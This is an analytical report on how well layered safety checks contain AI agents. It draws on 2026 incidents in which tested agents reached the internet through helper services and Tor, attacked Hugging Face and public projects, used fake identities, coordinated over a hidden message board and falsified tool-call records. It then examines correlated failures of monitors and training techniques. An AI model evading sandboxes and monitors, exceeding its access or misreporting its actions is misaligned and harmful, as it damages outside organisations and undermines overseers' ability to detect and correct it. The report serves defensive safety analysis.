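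An audit needs some cooperation from the company, though less than an internal check does. A company that recognised the auditors' accounts could give them the unmodified chatbot, so auditors would have to resemble ordinary users or collect replies from volunteers. Participants with the covert version were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. But the subject came up only two or three times per participant in eight weeks, on average, so each person had very little evidence to judge from.

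## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about placement

In 2026 several AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had placed checks at different layers, and some agents worked hard to get around them, so the incidents help show which checks work. But they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary commercial agent would behave this way, because the testers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

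### The AI Security Institute's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into simulated computer networks and find a hidden piece of data, and AISI intended them to attack only those networks. OpenAI (2026), whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took part, reports that the instructions listed the networks in scope but didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

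AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that isolated them from its other systems. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

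The sandbox held, but no agent tried to break out of it, so this is weak evidence of its strength. AISI had also set it up to protect its own systems, whereas the failure was in protecting the rest of the internet. A list of permitted websites might not have helped either. An agent can download a tool from GitHub, where programmers share code, or propose malicious code there, and the network carries both as encrypted connections to the same site.

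On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert when it detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had triggered the alert by using Tor to get around restrictions at GitHub. The alert contained nothing about malicious code or fake identities, and staff found the malicious code by reviewing the agent's activity. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI accepts that a monitor built to follow the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

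The maintainer refused the change, so the malicious code never became part of the project, though a more hurried maintainer might have approved it. AISI found no harm from any of the 19 actions, but warned that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face, also in July, began in ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. When one agent tried to connect directly, the network controls blocked it. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that had internet access to download it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to send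 requests through it.

The package service became a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. It had permission to use the internet, and it used that permission on behalf of agents that had none. The control on direct connections worked, but it didn't cover this route, so mediation was incomplete.

The agents also used the service to leave messages for each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three researchers are from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, and spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

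OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that on 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI investigated again, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of that response didn't realise how significant the message board was. By 8 July agents had regained internet access.

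The June alert worked and the responders identified its cause, but the decision that followed was wrong. An alert can't stop an activity by itself, so a check that relies on alerts is no better than the people or rules that determine the response. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a combination of security signals, which a language model helps to sort, revealed the breach. The company didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert, about unusual requests involving identities and permissions, came on 19 July, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face.

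The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had evidence only of the incident's effect and OpenAI only of its source, so they had to compare their records to identify it.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did, but only after the agents had taken credentials and some internal data. A safety check at another layer then hindered the investigation. Hugging Face sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This is an example of the observation limit. The company had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

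### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI had not given the test agents the safeguards it uses in its products. After the incident, it measured how likely a model was to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reported that this tendency "can drop" more than 100-fold with the production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), compared with the simpler prompts it uses to test research models. Its technical report describes the experiments as preliminary, and the wording leaves open whether a drop that large was typical.

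Instructions could plausibly have a large effect because many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and a few refused to take part. Yet Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. In terms of the end-to-end argument, these agents met the knowledge premise but not the cooperation premise.

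Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough for a large group of agents. If each of N agents independently has a chance p of attacking an outside system, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of attacking, at least one attack is practically certain. Cutting each agent's chance to 0.01% still leaves a 63% chance of at least one attack. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and an agent that found a way out could tell the others. A prompt that improves each agent's behaviour therefore doesn't replace a barrier that applies to all of them.

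OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve how well its monitoring detects this kind of behaviour.

The agents also tried to falsify the records that a later check might read. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made a tool call appear different from what really happened. All the examples were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different copy of the records, but the two reports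 don't establish whether they do.

### Test environments that were online by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The tests came from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had intended the tests to be offline, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. The only barrier was the prompt, which wrongly told the models that the tests were offline.

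The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. An outside check caught part of one incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

In another incident, the model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real. A follow-up published in September (Anthropic, 2026) weakened this evidence for a check inside the model. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original run, the model continued the attack in most of the repeats. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claim that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, but it kept taking harmful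 actions when researchers made the evidence against this clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

When Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents, one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. Reading an agent's reasoning gives a check more information about the agent's plans, but it also makes the check rely on the agent's description of the facts, as the Chicago gateway would.

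Anthropic's first search had also missed an incident from January, which the company found in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. OpenAI's models also had an incident in Irregular's tests, when a fictional target had the same name as a real website. One misconfigured environment had therefore broken the isolation that two developers relied on.

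OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring in August, which increased the computing needed for parts of its training by about 20%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that on 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot through a service that looks up internet addresses. As in July, the agent had no direct connection but could reach the internet through a helper service. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions and paused training again. By then it had also disclosed dozens of other incidents since July, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

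### Outside refusals and low-level alarms

The table shows how long the agents' activity lasted before somebody noticed it. The times are approximate.

| Activity | What revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious package on PyPI | PyPI's automatic security | 1 hour |
| Actions in AISI's test | AISI's network monitoring | Up to 3 days |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security monitoring | 2 to 5 days |
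| Renewed internet access at OpenAI | OpenAI's alert about identities and permissions | 11 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | A search of old transcripts | Up to 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | A further search | 7 months |

These cases give some support to placing checks at the point of effect. The maintainer, PyPI and Hugging Face all caught something the testers' own controls had let through. They also had a strong reason to look because the code or systems were theirs. But the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked had the same reason and noticed nothing. The maintainer did best because the project required approval before a change took effect, while PyPI and Hugging Face acted only after some of the damage had occurred.

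There is also a good case for simple checks low in the stack. AISI's network monitor could raise an alarm without interpreting the agent's plan, and nothing the agent said could prevent the alarm. At OpenAI, an alert about identities and permissions exposed agents whose reasoning nobody was monitoring. But these signals depend on the agent doing something unusual. If the AISI agent had used only ordinary connections to GitHub, its traffic might have looked like any other download. People also had to work out what each alert meant, and in June OpenAI's staff did so but still made the wrong decision.

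The incidents are too few and too different to show which kind of check is more reliable. The record also excludes any attacks that a sandbox quietly prevented and any that nobody has found. AISI has looked for undiscovered attacks by scanning about 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Most of the accounts come from organisations whose own controls had failed. OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues and could redact non-public information. The questions the two sides agreed on did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so OpenAI is the only source for the 100-fold figure.

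The evidence is clearer on isolation. Low layers can enforce a rule such as "no data leaves this test environment" without information about an agent's purpose, provided the controls cover every helper service as well as direct connections. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Complete isolation would also have kept OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, though they could still have damaged systems inside the test environment.

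Complete isolation would have meant giving up the realism AISI wanted. It now plans narrower network access and live monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Without such controls, the last check on a dangerous test may be an outsider such as the GitHub maintainer, who never agreed to take part.

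## Whether several incomplete checks add up to a sufficient one

In AISI's test, a human maintainer rejected malicious code after AISI's own controls had let an agent submit it. Layered defence, or defence in depth, is meant to work this way. No check has to be complete, because another may catch what it misses. This challenges the end-to-end argument, which holds that an incomplete check below the ends is useful mainly for performance. If several incomplete checks together make harm very rare, a company may not need a complete one.

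### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that each of three checks misses 10% of bad cases, and that any one of them can block an action. If they fail independently, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the share of bad cases that passes all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. A single safety technique might fail 1% of the time. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time are individually much worse, but if they are independent, they all fail together only once in 10 billion cases.

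Now suppose that a share c of bad cases defeats every check for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure, and that the checks fail independently on the rest. If each check still misses a share p of all bad cases, its miss rate on the rest is

q = (p − c) / (1 − c)

and n checks together miss

M = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

With p at 10% and c at 2%, q is about 8.2%.

| Number of checks | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with a 2% shared weakness |
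|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Three independent checks would let through about one in 1,000 attempted bad payments, compared with about 20 for three checks with the shared weakness. A fourth similar check would stop one more bad payment in every 2,000 attempts. Reducing the shared weakness from 2% to 1% would stop about 20 more in every 2,000, without adding a check.

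For the invoice agent, the shared weakness might be false goods receipts. If a policy check, an AI judge and an auditor all relied on the same receipts database, they would all approve a payment supported by a false receipt.

The multiplication is also valid only if each check can block an action by itself. Some systems save computing by using a lightweight first stage, such as Anthropic's probe, to select the cases a second stage examines. If a system blocks an action only when both stages flag it, a miss by either stage lets it through, so two independent checks that each miss 10% of bad actions together miss 19% instead of 1%. If every check can block by itself, however, more good actions are stopped too. Three checks that each wrongly stop 1% of good payments will together stop about 3%.

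### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software reliable with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The expected gain depended on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to qualify for the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

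Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, and if their failures had been independent, the expected number was only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Programs from both universities had the same faults, so being taught together doesn't explain the result. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of the points is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. The programmers also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest. People may make the same mistakes without any contact because the same parts of a problem are difficult for everyone.

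Programs can also fail on the same test because of different mistakes. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that many faults behind the joint failures seemed unrelated, and that some were in completely different parts of the programs. So two checks with different designs aren't necessarily independent.

The extra programs still helped. According to the reply, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million tests, and a majority vote among three failed about 40 times, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been expected to fail about once, given their individual failure rates, which would have been an improvement of several hundred times.

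Critics blamed Knight and Leveson's result on poor development methods. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA study had reached the same conclusion with programs written under a method close to one the critics used. They also stressed that they had shown only that failures weren't independent for one problem, not that N-version programming never works.

### Do AI systems fail together?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 predicted. Many made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle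 that contains them.

Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and the other two programs in a group can usually outvote a single bad one. Voting did much less to correct mistakes that programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming problems and found that voting among programs by different models achieved less than half of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected improvement.

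These experiments use majority votes, which fail when two of three programs fail. A set of safety checks fails only if every check misses the problem, so the numbers don't apply directly. But AI judges, like the programs, make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, so replacing every judge with a better one could reduce the number of mistakes but leave the judges with a larger share of them in common.

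Reading a model's internal activity instead of its written answer doesn't make errors less correlated across models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the two methods on pairs of models that judged the same claims. Both models in a pair wrongly accepted 13.3% of false claims with written answers and 9.1% with internal probes. The rate fell because the probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

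Adding a check that works differently from the first can catch more than adding a similar one. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A list of fixed text patterns missed 13.4%, and only 1.3% got past both the list and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

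Most of Yang's test cases came from the developers of the fixed rules, who had added rules when some of those cases exposed gaps. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a separate set of cases about cloud systems, which they weren't written to cover. Yang also warns that the study's failure to detect a link between the rules' mistakes and the judges' doesn't prove that the mistakes are independent.

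### Shared weaknesses in AI training

Safety training can have the same problem as safety checks. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three fit easily into how companies now train models. These are training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

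All three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. For example, a model might learn early in its training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims, and then behave well under all three techniques for the wrong reason. All three could also fail if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

Dung and Mai found that debate and representation engineering make a better combination. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but fails if the AIs cooperate against the judge. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Cooperation between AIs wouldn't defeat it, but a model that became deceptive early might evade it. Under six of the seven conditions, at least one of the two techniques should still work. Neither solves the problem of a model that behaves well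 in training and then dangerously in new situations.

Dung and Mai call their theoretical comparison exploratory. It gives a mostly yes-or-no judgement for each pair and no probabilities, so researchers can use it to look for shared failures but not to estimate how often they will occur. Its practical advice is that, when techniques are layered, research on one that fails in unusual ways can be worth more than research on a more reliable one that fails in the usual ways.

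### An attacker who looks for the shared weakness

A joint miss rate of 2% is an average over some collection of bad cases, and an attacker doesn't have to choose from them at random. Even 100 random attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success at a miss rate of 2.05%, compared with about 10% at 0.1%. After the first success, the attacker can repeat the method that worked, and the checks may then miss nearly every attack.

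Adding identical copies of a check doesn't help, because an attack that passes one copy passes them all. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) note in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that many people considered such copies useless against systematic attacks and doubted that even different checks would help much. They argue that probability is still a sound way to study the question, and that some lessons from accidental failures apply to deliberate attacks. However, a check's probability of failing changes with the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that one safeguard let through 3% of attacks by one automated method and 19% by another.

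Several checks can still make an attacker's search much harder. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI called for overlapping, independent controls, so that agents would have to bypass all of them at once. How much this helps depends on what the attacker learns from each failure. Suppose an attack has three separate parts, one for each check, and a random version of each part has a 10% chance of working. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded needs 1,000 attempts on average, while one who learns which check stopped the attack, and can keep the parts that work, needs only about 30.

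OpenAI's agents were closer to the second situation, because they passed one barrier at a time and shared what they learned. This kind of learning also makes it hard for designers of fixed rules to decide whether to explain refusals. Hong and colleagues think that explaining each refusal helped agents finish honest work, but an attacker can use the same explanation to work out what to change.

### What an incomplete low-level check can add

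A low-level check can be useful even if it misses many bad cases. The table gives four possible benefits and a condition for each.

| Benefit | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Less work for the final check | The agent can't pay new suppliers, so staff don't have to investigate them | Staff still review the other payments |
| Protection when higher layers fail | Halting the chips stops an agent that has taken over the operating system | The agent can't alter the mechanism that halts them |
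| Speed | A network gateway refuses a connection immediately, while a review of the log may take days | The rule is simple enough to apply immediately |
| A different signal | AISI's network alarm detected Tor traffic, whatever the agent wrote about its plans | The harmful behaviour changes that signal |

Koch gives an example of the first benefit. A rule that only approved vendors may receive orders is much easier to enforce if the purchasing agent has only purchasing tools and passwords that give limited access. An agent with wider access might have many other ways to spend money, and the check would have to cover them all.

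The second and fourth benefits do the most to reduce shared failures. If the policy check, the log and the AI judge all run on one operating system, an agent that takes over that system can defeat all three, but it can't defeat a stop mechanism in the chip the same way.

Speed matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a thief.

### How an extra layer can do harm

An extra check can make people trust the rest of a system too much, as the M.I.T. programmers did when they relied on the network's checksums. N-version programming had the same effect on some of its supporters. Knight and Leveson report arguments that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and even a suggestion that companies get software by mail order from hobbyists. If the checks share a weakness, lowering the quality of each one makes the whole system less safe than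 a calculation that assumes independent failures would predict.

Adding a check also adds software that an attacker can exploit, as the flaws in products that inspect encrypted traffic showed. OpenAI had set up its package service partly to reduce its agents' direct contact with the outside, but the agents got out through it. Many research jobs shared one set of login details for the service, which made the agents' message board possible. OpenAI now recommends assuming that models may attack the controls themselves.

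This risk can easily cancel the benefit of one more similar check. In the example with a 2% shared weakness, the fourth check reduces the joint miss rate by only 0.05 percentage points. If a flaw in the new check lets through one extra bad case in 2,000, the company gains nothing by adding the check.

People may also neglect the final check because they expect earlier ones to have caught any problems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States sent more guards to its nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could reduce security, because one failure may affect several guards at once, guards may leave the work to each other, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

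The evidence for this is mixed. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can reduce security. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, agrees that these effects deserve careful thought but argues that they don't show that extra guards have little benefit. His reply also applies to AI checks. A company can limit these harms by making one person responsible for the final check and testing that check separately, so that good results from the earlier checks can't hide its failures.

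### Which bad cases does it catch that the others miss?

The value of a proposed layer depends on the bad cases that get past all the existing ones. The extra share of bad cases it would catch is

P(existing checks all miss) × P(new check catches, given that they all miss)

This formula doesn't include the new check's overall accuracy, which Yang found can be a poor guide to how much the check helps. Adding rules about cloud systems to the fixed patterns cut the patterns' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had missed. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but caught a few that the judges had missed.

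In the same data, four AI judges together failed to stop 19 of the 560 dangerous actions, and adding the fixed rules reduced this to two. The rules with any single judge failed to stop between 7 and 14, so two different checks did better than four similar ones. These figures include requests for human review as failures. If a person reliably handles those requests, the four judges missed only five and did better than most of the pairs, so the value of a layer can depend on whether somebody acts on its warnings.

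Suppose the company with the invoice agent has three checks that rely on its records, and 20 of 1,000 attempted bad payments are based on false receipts. A fourth check, an AI judge, might catch 90% of all bad payments and still miss all 20. If a manager instead recounted a random half of the deliveries before payment, the recount would catch about ten of the 20 but miss most other kinds of fraud. Tested alone, the recount would look weaker than the judge, but added to the three existing checks, it would prevent about 20 times as many losses. If the company already had the recount and stopped it to pay for the judge, its losses would nearly double.

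Sometimes the layers together already have the information needed to catch an error, but don't combine it. A purchasing system might record an order for 100 pumps at $200 each, while the warehouse records the arrival of 40. A check on either record alone would pass a bill for $20,000. Three-way matching, which compares the order, the delivery record and the bill, would reveal the error. Combining the checks' verdicts wouldn't be enough, because each verdict would be "allow".

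If a good case and a bad one look the same to every layer, combining the layers' information can't distinguish them. Layered defence therefore only partly answers the end-to-end argument. It can make harm rare where at least one layer has the necessary information, but where none does, the company needs a check closer to the goods.

A company also needs many test cases to confirm that harm is rare. If no bad case in a test gets past all the checks, the company can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below about 3/n, where n is the number of bad cases. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 bad cases. These would have to include frauds with false receipts, because the checks could catch 3,000 frauds with accurate receipts and still miss those with false ones, which is the one weakness the checks share.
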